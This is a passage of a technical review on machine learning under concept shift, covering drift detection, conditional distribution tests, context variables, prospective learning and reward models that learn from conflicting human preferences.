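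DDM and ADWIN receive only a sequence recording whether each prediction was right or wrong. That sequence has the same distribution before and after the change, so neither method can detect the change except by chance.

With two labels, each disputed message either turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one:

new error = old error + P(right becomes wrong) − P(wrong becomes right)

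The two probabilities on the right add up to the disagreement rate δ. If the error rate stays the same, they are equal, so each is δ/2. The second can't exceed the old error rate, so a rule change can leave the error rate the same only if δ is at most twice the old error rate. If the program was always right before, its new error rate is δ, so any change raises it. A program that was wrong on 30% of messages could have the same error rate after a change that affects 60% of them.

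### Comparing labels on similar inputs

With only ten message types, it is easy to test the rule directly by comparing how often each type is flagged in the old and new data. In the example above, types 4 and 5 would go from always flagged to never flagged.

Most real inputs, such as whole messages, never occur twice, so we usually can't compare the labels given to the same input. If P(X) is known to be the same in both datasets, we can instead use an ordinary two-sample test on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, because only a changed rule could make the joint distributions differ. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) points out that such a test can't establish that the rule changed when P(X) may also differ. For example, a product launch that brought in more type 1 messages would make the joint distributions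 differ even if the labelling rule stayed the same.

A conditional two-sample test instead checks whether P(Y|X) is the same in both datasets, whether or not P(X) differs. If no input occurs in both datasets, a single, very irregular rule could account for even a full reversal of the labels, as in Ben-David and colleagues' example with odd and even multiples. Tests therefore assume some form of smoothness, meaning that nearly identical inputs have nearly identical label probabilities.

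*Distance and Kernel-Based Measures* notes that much of the earlier work tests only whether the average of Y given X differs between datasets. This is enough for yes-or-no labels, because the average is the probability of a "yes" and so determines the whole distribution, but not for numerical labels, which can become more spread out while their average stays the same.

Hu and Lei developed a more general test in *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020). In outline, it works like this:

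1. Choose a score for each pair of input and label, which should be high for pairs that are more typical of the new data than of the old.
2. For each new example, find the share of old examples with a score at least as high, counting ties as half. Old examples get more weight if their inputs are more common in the new data.
3. Average these shares. If the rule is the same, the average should be close to 0.5, and a much lower value is evidence that the rule has changed.

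If the inputs have the same distribution in both datasets, all the weights are equal. Suppose the old data come from team A and the new data from team B, and a message scores 1 if its label contradicts A's rule and 0 otherwise. The share is 0 for the 40% of B's messages whose labels contradict A's rule and 0.5 for the rest, so the average share is 0.3.

The test's power depends on the score. If the score were the program's mistakes, the test would miss changes that leave the error rate the same, as DDM does. A better score for that example would be high for unflagged messages of types 4 and 5, which occur only in the new data. In practice, one can set aside part of each dataset and train a classifier on it to find such combinations of input and label.

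When the input distributions differ, the weights must be estimated from the data, and errors in them can be mistaken for a changed rule. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) adds a correction for the resulting bias. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) compares each new example mainly with old examples that have similar inputs. Its guarantee requires the neighbourhood size h to shrink towards zero while n₁hᵈ grows without limit, where n₁ is the number of old examples and d is the number of input features.

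The quantity n₁hᵈ is roughly the number of old examples near a given input. If inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube, 10,000 old examples and h = 0.1 give about 100 neighbours with two features. With ten features, the expected number is 0.000001. Comparing neighbours directly will therefore not work for inputs such as text or photographs, unless a model first reduces them to a few relevant features.

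### Betting that the rule has changed

Conditional two-sample tests compare two fixed datasets. If someone repeats such a test after every new label and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm grows with each repetition. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) uses conformal test martingales, which remain valid when checked after every new label.

The method works like a series of bets that the data have changed, starting with a capital of 1. Each new labelled example gets a p-value that measures how strange it is compared with earlier ones. Vovk's label-conditional version compares each message only with earlier messages that have the same label, flagged or unflagged. If nothing has changed and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

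To bet, the gambler chooses a multiplier for the capital at each possible p-value. The multipliers must average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. For example, a bet could multiply the capital by 4 if the p-value is at most 0.1 and by 2/3 otherwise, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1.

If nothing has changed, the expected capital stays at 1 however long the betting continues. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were greater than 5%, a gambler who stopped there would have an expected capital above 1, which is impossible. Raising an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% over the whole stream, and waiting until it reaches 100 limits that chance to at most 1%.

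Suppose team A labels messages for a long time before the labelling switches to team B's policy. A message is strange if its label contradicts A's rule. After the switch, 40% of messages are strange and have very small p-values, so each multiplies the capital by 4. Most of the others multiply it by 2/3. The capital typically grows by about half with each message and passes 20 after about seven.

However, the same bet loses money while the labelling rule stays the same. The capital typically shrinks by a fifth per message, so after 100 messages without a change, it would take more than 50 messages from team B to bring the capital back to 1. One remedy is to restart with a capital of 1 every month, but the 5% limit then applies to each month separately.

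Label-conditional p-values compare examples within each label, so they respond to changes in P(X|Y), not to changes in how common each label is. When P(X) stays the same, any change in the labelling rule also changes P(X|Y), except where the inputs carry no information about the labels. But a covariate shift can change P(X|Y) too. If a product launch makes type 1 more common, the mix of flagged messages changes even though the rule stays the same.

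Vovk also combines the method with a second martingale that monitors the labels alone. The product of the two capitals is a valid test of whether anything has changed, and each capital measures the evidence for one kind of change. For example, a capital of 40 from the first martingale and 0.5 from the second would give a product of 20, with all the evidence pointing to a concept shift.

A conformal test martingale needs examples from before a change to detect it. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tested these martingales on a harmful change in label frequency. When the change was present from the start, the martingale's capital didn't grow, because all the examples in the stream came from the same changed distribution. When the change came early in deployment, only a small fraction of runs detected it, even though it reduced accuracy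 by more than 10%. Likewise, if a new client has followed B's policy from the first label, the martingale needs to start with some of A's labelled messages to detect the difference.

### Late and missing labels

All these methods detect a change more slowly if labels are late or scarce. Suppose a client receives 100 messages a day, checks a random 5% of them, and records the results three weeks later. The 24 labels DDM needed to detect a full reversal would take about five days to collect. With the three-week delay, the alarm would come about 26 days after the change, by which time the program would have mislabelled more than 2,000 messages.

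Random checks give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but in many applications the program's own decisions determine which labels arrive. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated a lender that always learnt the outcome for approved applicants but checked only 10% of those the model flagged as risky. Recall, the share of truly risky applicants whom the model flagged, was on average 0.43 too low when calculated from the available labels alone.

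One correction fills in each missing label with the model's own estimated probabilities, adjusted to match the labels that have arrived. In tests, this left recall only about 0.02 too low on average. Another correction counts each checked applicant from the flagged group ten times, to represent the nine who went unchecked. It left recall about 0.03 too low on average, and its results varied about four times as much.

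The second correction has an advantage for detecting a changed rule. The first uses probabilities estimated from labels that arrived under the old rule, so the estimates continue to reflect that rule until enough new labels arrive. Prati and de Faria note that these estimates lag behind the stream by the length of the delay. Filling in labels can improve estimates of performance while the rule is stable, but it adds no evidence about whether the rule has changed.

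### Changed rules and changed label frequencies

An error rate can rise just because one label has become more common. Suppose a program correctly flags 90% of the messages that need a flag (its recall) and correctly ignores 70% of the rest (its specificity). If half the messages need a flag, its error rate is 20%. If only a tenth do, its error rate is 28%, even though its recall and specificity haven't changed.

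Prati and de Faria monitor recall and specificity separately because neither depends on how common the labels are, provided P(X|Y) stays the same. Their detector updates recall only when a positive example arrives and specificity only when a negative one does, then compares both with reference values from an earlier period. They set its threshold by simulation so that the probability of at least one false alarm during a whole run is about 5%.

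The table compares this detector with DDM on simulated streams. "Extra false alarms" is how much the probability of a false alarm rises when only the label frequencies change. The last two columns give the probability of detecting a sudden drop of 0.2.

| Detector | False alarms, no change | Extra false alarms | Specificity drop detected | Recall drop detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 6.5% | +4.5 points | 93% | 41% |
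| DDM, run separately for each label | 20.8% | −3.3 points | 96% | 79% |
| Recall and specificity | 5.4% | −0.2 points | 86% | 53% |

DDM's results varied widely around its average. It had no extra false alarms when recall and specificity were equal, but up to 70 percentage points more when recall was 90% and specificity was 70%. Running DDM separately for each label removed this problem, but this version raised a false alarm in a fifth of the runs with its default settings. The recall-and-specificity detector avoided both problems but missed nearly half of the recall drops. Recall drops are hard to detect when positive examples are rare. In shorter streams, the detection probability rose from 19% with about 25 positives after the change to 85% with about 250.

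This approach also detects some of the rule changes that leave the error rate the same. In the earlier example, the program flags types 1 to 4. When the client goes from wanting types 1 to 5 flagged to wanting only types 1 to 3, recall rises from 0.8 to 1 and specificity falls from 1 to 0.86. But if the client replaces type 5 with type 6, the program still misses one of the five types that need a flag, and both measures stay the same. Detecting that change requires a method that also uses the inputs.

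The results on real data are less encouraging. When Prati and de Faria resampled real streams to keep the inputs within each class stable, their detector found 90% to 98% of the artificial changes on three datasets. But it raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs when they kept the original order of the data on electricity prices and airline delays. They attribute much of this to real changes in P(X|Y), which the detector cannot distinguish from the changes they had introduced. They also made the artificial changes by shuffling the values of important input features, not by relabelling examples, so these were not pure changes of the labelling rule.

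### Two evaluations from 2026

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods on six artificial streams and two real ones. They retrained a classifier after each alarm and measured its AUC (also called AUROC) over the stream. They didn't measure how quickly each method raised an alarm.

On the artificial streams, the six methods that compare windows of data, including ADWIN, all averaged 0.55 with a simple classifier called naive Bayes and about 0.60 with a more flexible decision tree. Adaptive random forest, which keeps many trees and replaces the ones that perform badly, reached 0.94 with the same type of tree.

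Khan and Sadaoui conclude that ensembles, which combine several models, adapt most reliably. Their results support this for the complete systems they tested, but provide little evidence about the detectors. In two of the artificial streams, called "Mixed", the standard generator alternates between a rule and its full reversal. A classifier that never adapted would average the two and have an AUC of about 0.5. The classifiers paired with window-based detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on these streams, so they gained almost nothing from the alarms. The alarms may have come late, or retraining on a window of 50 examples may have worked badly, but the AUC can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

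In the results on real data, the scores for the first five window-based methods match those for five error-rate detectors, in the same order and to two decimal places, including an unusually low 0.38. Either the choice of detector made hardly any difference or one of the tables contains a mistake.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, focus on the alarms. They tested ten detectors, including DDM and ADWIN, on 16 streams with known change points. An alarm within a set period after a change counts as a detection, and further alarms in that period count as repeats, not as false alarms. The overall score is

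share of changes detected × (1 − share of alarms that were false) × (1 − delay / longest allowed delay)

If a detector found 80% of changes, a quarter of its alarms were false, and its average delay was 30% of the limit, it would score 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.42.

No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked first for the share of changes it detected and was among the fastest, but it often raised false alarms. DDM raised few false alarms but was slow, and its overall score varied a lot with the classifier's settings. Detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones. Iovine and colleagues used default settings throughout and acknowledge that this probably put some methods at a disadvantage.

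They also show that earlier comparisons depended heavily on the classifier whose mistakes the detectors monitored. On one stream, under an older scoring formula, DDM scored 29.6 with a naive Bayes classifier, beating ADWIN and a third method. With a decision tree, it scored 1.1, the lowest of the three. DDM got the winning score despite missing 70% of the changes, because the formula gave so much credit for avoiding false alarms.

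To compare detectors more fairly, Iovine and colleagues gave each one the mistakes of the same simple classifier, which divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. However, the benchmark only tests whether detectors catch a rising error rate. The researchers do not treat a fall in the error rate as a reason for an alarm, and a rule change that only moves the errors to other inputs would go undetected.

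### How much of a performance drop comes from the rule?

A model may do worse on new data because the inputs have become harder, because the labelling rule has changed, or both. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) used data from 2019 to 2024 to study models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They trained the models on one school year and tested them on later ones. Over four years, the most stable model lost about 0.03 in AUC and the least stable lost about 0.17.

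Lee and colleagues discuss these losses as concept drift, but their comparison can't separate a changed rule from changed inputs. The number of students in the data fell from 437,500 in the second year to 50,896 in the last, and the share of correct answers fell from 72.8% in the first year to 66.0% in the last. The later students may have been different, or similar students may have started to behave differently.

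With labelled data from both periods, it is possible to divide the loss. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) introduced a method called DISDE for this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of an input in the old and new data. DISDE defines a shared input distribution, s(x), proportional to

p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is large only for inputs that are reasonably common in both. It then goes from the old data to the new in three steps and measures how much the error changes at each one:

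1. Keep the old rule, but move from the old inputs to the shared inputs.
2. Keep the shared inputs, but move from the old rule to the new one.
3. Keep the new rule, but move from the shared inputs to the new inputs.

The second step gives the part of the loss due to the rule, and the other two give the part due to the inputs.

Suppose there are ten equally common types of message. Our program flags types 1 to 4, but the old client wants types 1 to 5 flagged, so the program is wrong on type 5, or 10% of messages. In the new data, type 5 makes up 28% of messages and each other type 8%, and the client no longer wants type 4 flagged. The program is now wrong on types 4 and 5, or 36% of messages. Under the shared distribution, type 5 has a probability of 15.6% and each other type 9.4%.

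| Step | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old inputs to shared inputs | 10.0% | 15.6% | +5.6 points |
| Old rule to new rule | 15.6% | 24.9% | +9.4 points |
| Shared inputs to new inputs | 24.9% | 36.0% | +11.1 points |

About 9 points of the 26-point increase therefore come from the change in the rule and 17 from the change in the inputs. In practice p and q are unknown, so DISDE trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses the classifier's probabilities to weight the examples. If the two input distributions are identical, the first and third steps change nothing, so the whole increase comes from the rule.

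DISDE explains a loss of performance, so, like DDM, it can miss a rule change that leaves overall performance the same. If a new rule only moves the program's mistakes to other inputs that are equally common, the second step shows no change. The result also applies only to inputs that occur in both datasets, because the two rules can't be compared on inputs that occur in only one.

### How common are rule changes?

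*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used DISDE to study real differences between places, periods and groups of people. Its collection, WhyShift, draws on five tabular datasets, including US census data on income and records of traffic accidents. Changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift, and accounted for most of the drop in about four out of five pairs of datasets where performance fell significantly.

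This is the best available evidence that changes in P(Y|X) matter in practice, but it doesn't show how often they matter in general. Three of the five datasets come from the same census survey, and the count includes only pairs with a significant loss. The inputs usually changed as well, so these are not pure concept shifts. Earlier benchmarks had mostly studied changes in the inputs, often in images, where the correct label for a given picture tends to stay the same.

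Later studies of tabular data broadly agree but describe the cause differently. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared models on 15 prediction tasks and found that the loss of accuracy was strongly related to changes in how common each label was. This is compatible with the WhyShift result, because label shift also changes P(Y|X).

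Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 7,650 pairs of datasets in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They say such shifts are common in tables because of missing variables. Suppose a client flags type 4 messages only if they come from paying customers, but the messages don't show who pays. If paying customers send 70% of type 4 messages, the client flags 70% of them. If that share falls to 30%, the error rate of a program that always flags type 4 messages rises from 30% to 70% on those messages, although the client's policy hasn't changed.

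For a learner that receives only the messages, P(Y|X) has changed, and DISDE or a conditional two-sample test would correctly detect this. If the data included a column identifying paying customers, the same change would be a covariate shift, and a program that used the column would still label messages correctly. To find out whether the labelling policy itself has changed, the client could relabel some of the old messages using the full customer records. If the new labels match the old ones, the policy hasn't changed, and adding the missing column would help the program more than retraining it.

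## What extra information lets one model serve conflicting tasks?

A support program can serve teams A and B with a single model if every message comes with the name of the team it is for. The name is a context variable, an extra input t that indicates which labelling rule applies. The right label for a type 4 message depends on the team, but for team A it is always "flag". P(Y|X, t) is therefore the same throughout the data, even though P(Y|X) differs between the teams.

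The result that a model's errors on two tasks add up to at least δ no longer applies. It assumed one answer per input, and a model h(x, t) can answer differently for each team. How far the error can fall depends on how reliably t identifies the team. If context errors are equally common for every type of message, the lowest possible expected error is

δ · E[min(P(A|t), P(B|t))]

With equal shares and no context, this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, as before. If the name is always right, it is 0. If one name in twenty is wrong, it is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

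Hupkes and colleagues describe such indicators as a common remedy in natural language processing. If every review containing "it doesn't run" also states whether the product is software or mascara, the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. The shift can disappear altogether if the training and test data both include both kinds of product.

### When adding the context is not enough

The model must also be able to use the context. Take teams A and R, who disagree about everything. Let x be 1 for types 1 to 5 and 0 for the rest, let t be 0 for team A and 1 for team R, and let y be 1 for "flag". Then

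y = x XOR t

where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

A linear model computes a score b + w·x + v·t and flags the message if the score is positive.

| Team | x | t | Correct label | Linear score | Score with a product term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | – | b | −1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | flag | b + w | 1 |
| R | 0 | 1 | flag | b + v | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | – | b + w + v | −1 |

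The two "flag" rows need positive scores, which add up to 2b + w + v. The other two rows need scores of zero or less, but their scores have the same sum, so no choice of weights works. A linear model can get at most three of the four cases right. Cross-entropy training on equal numbers of each case does worse, because the gradients cancel at zero weights and the model predicts 0.5 for everything.

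The term v·t adds the same amount to every message's score for a given team, which moves the threshold for flagging but doesn't change how the messages rank. That is enough if the teams differ only in strictness, as with the two cut points for star ratings. It fails for teams A and B, even with a separate weight for each message type, because type 4 must score above type 6 for A and below it for B.

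The last column of the table comes from a model that also includes the product of x and t:

−1 + 2x + 2t − 4xt

The product lets the effect of x depend on t. The total weight on x is 2 for team A and −2 for team R, so x counts toward flagging for team A and against it for team R. A neural network with a hidden layer can learn an equivalent of the product by itself, though training doesn't always produce one.

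### Task names and written instructions

A task name only identifies a rule the model has already learnt from labelled examples. If team C signs up as a new client, its name doesn't indicate which of the 1,024 possible rules it uses. Technically, a new name is a covariate shift, because it is a new input to an unchanged rule P(Y|X, t). But Ben-David and colleagues' warning still applies, since labels for the old names don't constrain the labels for a new one.

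A written instruction such as "flag refund requests and complaints about delivery" describes the rule itself. A model that has learnt how such descriptions relate to labels can follow an instruction it has never seen. Hupkes and colleagues note that wording tasks as questions in this way lets a model switch tasks without further training.

Instructions can still be ambiguous. The one above doesn't specify whether a polite question about a late parcel is a complaint, so two teams could use the same instruction and want different labels. The error bound then applies again. Labelled examples in the prompt can reduce this ambiguity, within the limits described earlier.

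### Missing or wrong context

If the team name is missing when the program is in use, the original problem returns, and the lowest average error with equal shares is again δ/2. A model trained only on examples with names may not reach even this minimum when the name is blank. To reach it, developers can leave the name out of some training examples, so that the model learns the mixed proportions for those cases, or run the model once with each name and average the results, weighted by the teams' shares.

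A wrong team name can cause more errors than a missing one, because a perfectly trained model will apply the wrong team's rule and get every disputed message wrong. If a share w of the names is wrong, the error is w · δ, which is lower than the δ/2 of a model without names as long as fewer than half the names are wrong.

A model trained only on correct names learns to rely on them completely. If the training data contain the same share of wrong names as later use, cross-entropy training lowers the model's confidence to reflect the risk of a wrong name. With w = 0.05, the model still answers "flag" for a type 4 message marked "team A", but gives that answer a probability of 0.95.

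### Time as context

If an office follows team A's rule on weekdays and team R's at weekends, the date tells the program which rule applies. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, developed a theory for learners that use time in this way. After receiving data up to time t, a prospective learner commits to a whole sequence of predictors, one for each future step. Its prospective risk is its expected average loss over the entire future, given the data so far:

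R_t(h) = E[ lim sup (1/τ) · Σ loss(h_s(X_s), Y_s) | data up to t ]

The sum runs over the steps s from t + 1 to t + τ, and τ goes to infinity. The limit superior (lim sup) equals the ordinary limit if the average converges. With 0-1 loss, the prospective risk is the long-run error rate.

In one example, the input is the same at every step, so only the labels carry information. The label is 1 with probability p on odd steps and 1 − p on even steps. For p = 0.2, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

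- A learner that ignores time makes the same prediction at every step. If it always predicts 0, it is wrong 20% of the time on odd steps and 80% on even steps, or 50% on average. Always predicting 1 gives the same average.
- A learner that predicts 0 on odd steps and 1 on even steps is wrong 20% of the time on both.

The remaining 20% is noise that no learner can avoid. The pattern doesn't have to be built into the learner. De Silva and colleagues also tested one version without the assumption that the odd and even probabilities were related, and another without the assumption that the distribution changed at every step. Both reached the 20% minimum, but more slowly.

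A similar-looking sequence has no predictable long-term future. Suppose each label repeats the previous one with probability 0.1 and switches otherwise. This is a Markov process, meaning that the next label depends only on the current one. The best prediction for the next step is a switch, which is wrong 10% of the time. For k steps ahead, the lowest possible error is

½ · (1 − 0.8ᵏ)

This is 18% for two steps ahead, 34% for five and 45% for ten. The long-run average is 50%, so even a perfect prospective learner does no better than guessing. In the first example, an unusual label doesn't affect later ones, so knowing whether a step is odd or even remains just as useful. In the Markov process, each failure to switch reverses the pattern from then on, so the step number becomes less and less informative.

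The definition of risk matters here, because a learner that receives each label before predicting the next one could keep its error at 10% forever. Giving more weight to the near future also allows some success. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the lowest risk in the Markov example is 0.357.

### Experiments with time as an input

De Silva and colleagues train an ordinary network on the input and an encoding of the time, made up of sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. They prove that the prospective risk of a more general version of this method approaches the lowest possible value under two main conditions. The available sequences of predictors must include increasingly good approximations to the best one, and average losses on past data must become a reliable guide to future losses.

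In the simplest experiment, all the labels reverse every 20 steps. Inputs are numbers between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and the correct label alternates between the input's sign and the opposite sign. The network with time as an input approached zero risk. Three methods without the time input, including two designed for data that change over time, did not achieve low risk.

They then used the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Four tasks alternated, covering classes 1 to 5, 4 to 7, 6 to 9 and 8 to 10, and labels started from 1 in each task. An image of class 4 had label 4 in the first task and label 1 in the second. The network given the time again did much better than the others. If tasks are equally common, and so are the classes within each task, a model that ignores time must mislabel at least 35% of images.

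These tasks are not pure concept shifts, because the mix of images changes along with the labels. An experiment in the appendix comes closer to a pure shift by using only the first five classes and moving every label up by one in the second task. The tasks followed the Markov process above, except that the process returned to the first task every ten steps. These regular returns make the time informative again, so a learner that uses time can reduce its error to about 28%, compared with about 48% for one that ignores it. The network with time approached that 28% minimum. Without the returns, it did no better than a method that ignored time, as the theory predicts.

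How the time enters the network also matters. On CIFAR-10, adding it after the layers that process the image worked well, but attaching it to the image itself raised the risk by almost 0.2. The chosen waves also suited these tasks, because the sign task and the four image tasks all repeat every 40 steps, and one of the waves has exactly that period.

Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) compared ways of encoding time in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*. With a reversal every ten steps, waves worked well and powers of time (t, t², t³, ...) did badly. Powers did better than waves when the inputs and the class boundary both moved steadily in one direction. Choosing an encoding therefore requires knowing or guessing what kind of pattern to expect.

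Bai and colleagues also found that the network could handle irregular data, in which some steps had no examples and others had several. It needed about 250 examples to learn the reversal if it could reuse stored data, but nearly ten times as many if it saw each example only once. Decision trees with time as an input learnt faster than the network. The researchers call these results preliminary, and most come from simple artificial data.

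Describing the pattern in the prompt did not help the language models that De Silva and colleagues tested. The prompts explained that odd and even outcomes had different probabilities and listed up to 100 outcomes, but the predictions of Llama-7B and Gemma-7B did not improve as the list grew. The models also failed on sequences with one fixed probability, so the difficulty was not specific to probabilities that change over time. Both models are now old, and small by current standards.

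Time is useful as context only if the rule changes in a regular way. If a team changes its policy once, dates can separate the old messages from the new ones, but they can't predict what the new policy will be.

### People as context

Conflicting labels are common in the data that developers use to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The chatbot then trains to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model turns scores u into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula:

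P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward model trained on their pooled labels averages their preferences and suits neither user.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". It can be the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or a random lapse of attention. They prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average probability of beating the others.

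A Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a brief answer first, a detailed one second and a humorous one last. The other 40% rank the detailed answer first, the humorous one second and the brief one last.

| Answer | Preferred to brief | Preferred to detailed | Preferred to humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
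| Humorous | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model gives the detailed answer the highest score, although most annotators prefer the brief one to either of the others. If the developers had left out the humorous answer, the brief one would have won. It would also win if everyone in the majority falsely claimed to prefer humour to detail, because the detailed answer's average would fall to 40%, below the brief one's 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

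Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. In an example from the same paper, students use a chatbot for advice on college admissions, and most of them have no use for information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including the information lowers the answer's usefulness by one point for 80% of students and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. Average usefulness would rise by 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons would favor leaving the information out. No method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone.

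### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Another version divides the range of scores into steps and predicts a probability for each.

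A wide distribution can reveal disagreement because disputed answers win and lose in a different pattern from mediocre ones. An answer that everyone finds mediocre beats nearly all bad answers and loses to nearly all good ones. An answer that half the annotators love and half hate wins about half its comparisons, whether against good answers or bad ones. A model can represent this difference with a larger σ but not with a single score.

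The method doesn't identify who disagrees or why. As with teams A and R, comparisons from two equal-sized groups with exactly opposite rankings look like random choices unless the data record which comparisons came from the same person.

The researchers tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. In the version of DPL with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. DPL therefore detected the greater disagreement in the combined data without being given the criterion used for each comparison.

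They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The "jailbreak rate" in the table is how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. "Helpfulness accuracy" is how often it agreed with annotators about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful. The cautious versions rank each answer by the 1% quantile of its predicted scores, which is near the bottom of the range.

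| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and deviation | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, mean and deviation, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, steps | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, steps, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

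DPL alone raised the jailbreak rate, so the improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking. This ranking works because harmful answers to jailbreak prompts score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, which gives them a wide range of scores. The experiment tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

Caution can be the wrong response to disagreement. In the Pell Grant example, it would favour leaving out the grant information, because most students mildly dislike it. In HH-RLHF, the criterion behind each comparison is known, so developers could also train one reward model per criterion and combine the scores. DPL is more useful when nobody has recorded the context.

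### Reward models for individual users

A personalised reward model takes the user as an extra input. This input has to change how much particular features of an answer count towards its score. As with XOR, adding a separate term for the user isn't enough, because the term is the same for both answers and cancels when the model compares their scores.

Low-Rank Reward Modeling (LoRe) adapts one reward model to different users by giving each user a weight for each of a few shared "directions", which score answers in different ways. The user's reward is the weighted sum of those scores. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so with a single direction it can't represent two users with opposite tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights. On artificial users with conflicting tastes, its method got 89% of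 comparisons right with a single direction, while LoRe got 51% right. LoRe caught up when it had two directions, since one can then be the opposite of the other.

On the same artificial data, predictions were right 91% of the time with the user's own learnt preferences, about 58% with another user's, and 52% with one set of preferences for everyone. Another user's preferences did no worse than the shared ones because the tastes of two randomly chosen users conflicted only partly.

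The results were very different when Eldagla and colleagues used data from real people. They used two datasets that record who made each comparison, PRISM and Community Alignment. On both, a user's own learnt preferences predicted that user's choices no better than another user's preferences did. On Community Alignment, the shared preferences predicted about 67% of choices correctly, and removing the personal part of the model changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, learning from five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points.

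When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of comparisons per user, so the method wasn't simply too weak to find personal preferences. They acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker or take a form the method can't detect. They also could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracy, and report that LoRe's developers traced the higher figures to a data preparation bug.

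Other recent work reports more success:

- *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports 93.8% and 94.6% accuracy on two tests of personal preferences, CCAT and CMCC, from limited personal data. A general reward model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, reached 67.8% and 69.2%.
- *PerSPL* (2026) identifies each user's preferences from a small set of comparisons and also trains on a shared pool of unlabelled answers. It reports higher average accuracy than seven other methods on four benchmarks, for both familiar and new users.

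These results don't directly contradict the findings on PRISM and Community Alignment, because the data and methods differ. One reward model may also be more accurate than another for reasons other than its information about the user. Eldagla and colleagues tested the effect of that information more directly by replacing each user's information with someone else's.

Personalisation also depends on suitable information about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that personalised reward models usually rely on a lasting user identifier or a record of past interactions. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares six methods that learn from a user's labelled comparisons, but could test them on only one of its three groups of tasks, because users in the other two had a history but no labelled comparisons. If the user can answer a few questions, *Efficient Personalization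 of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) offers an efficient way to estimate preferences from choices between options.

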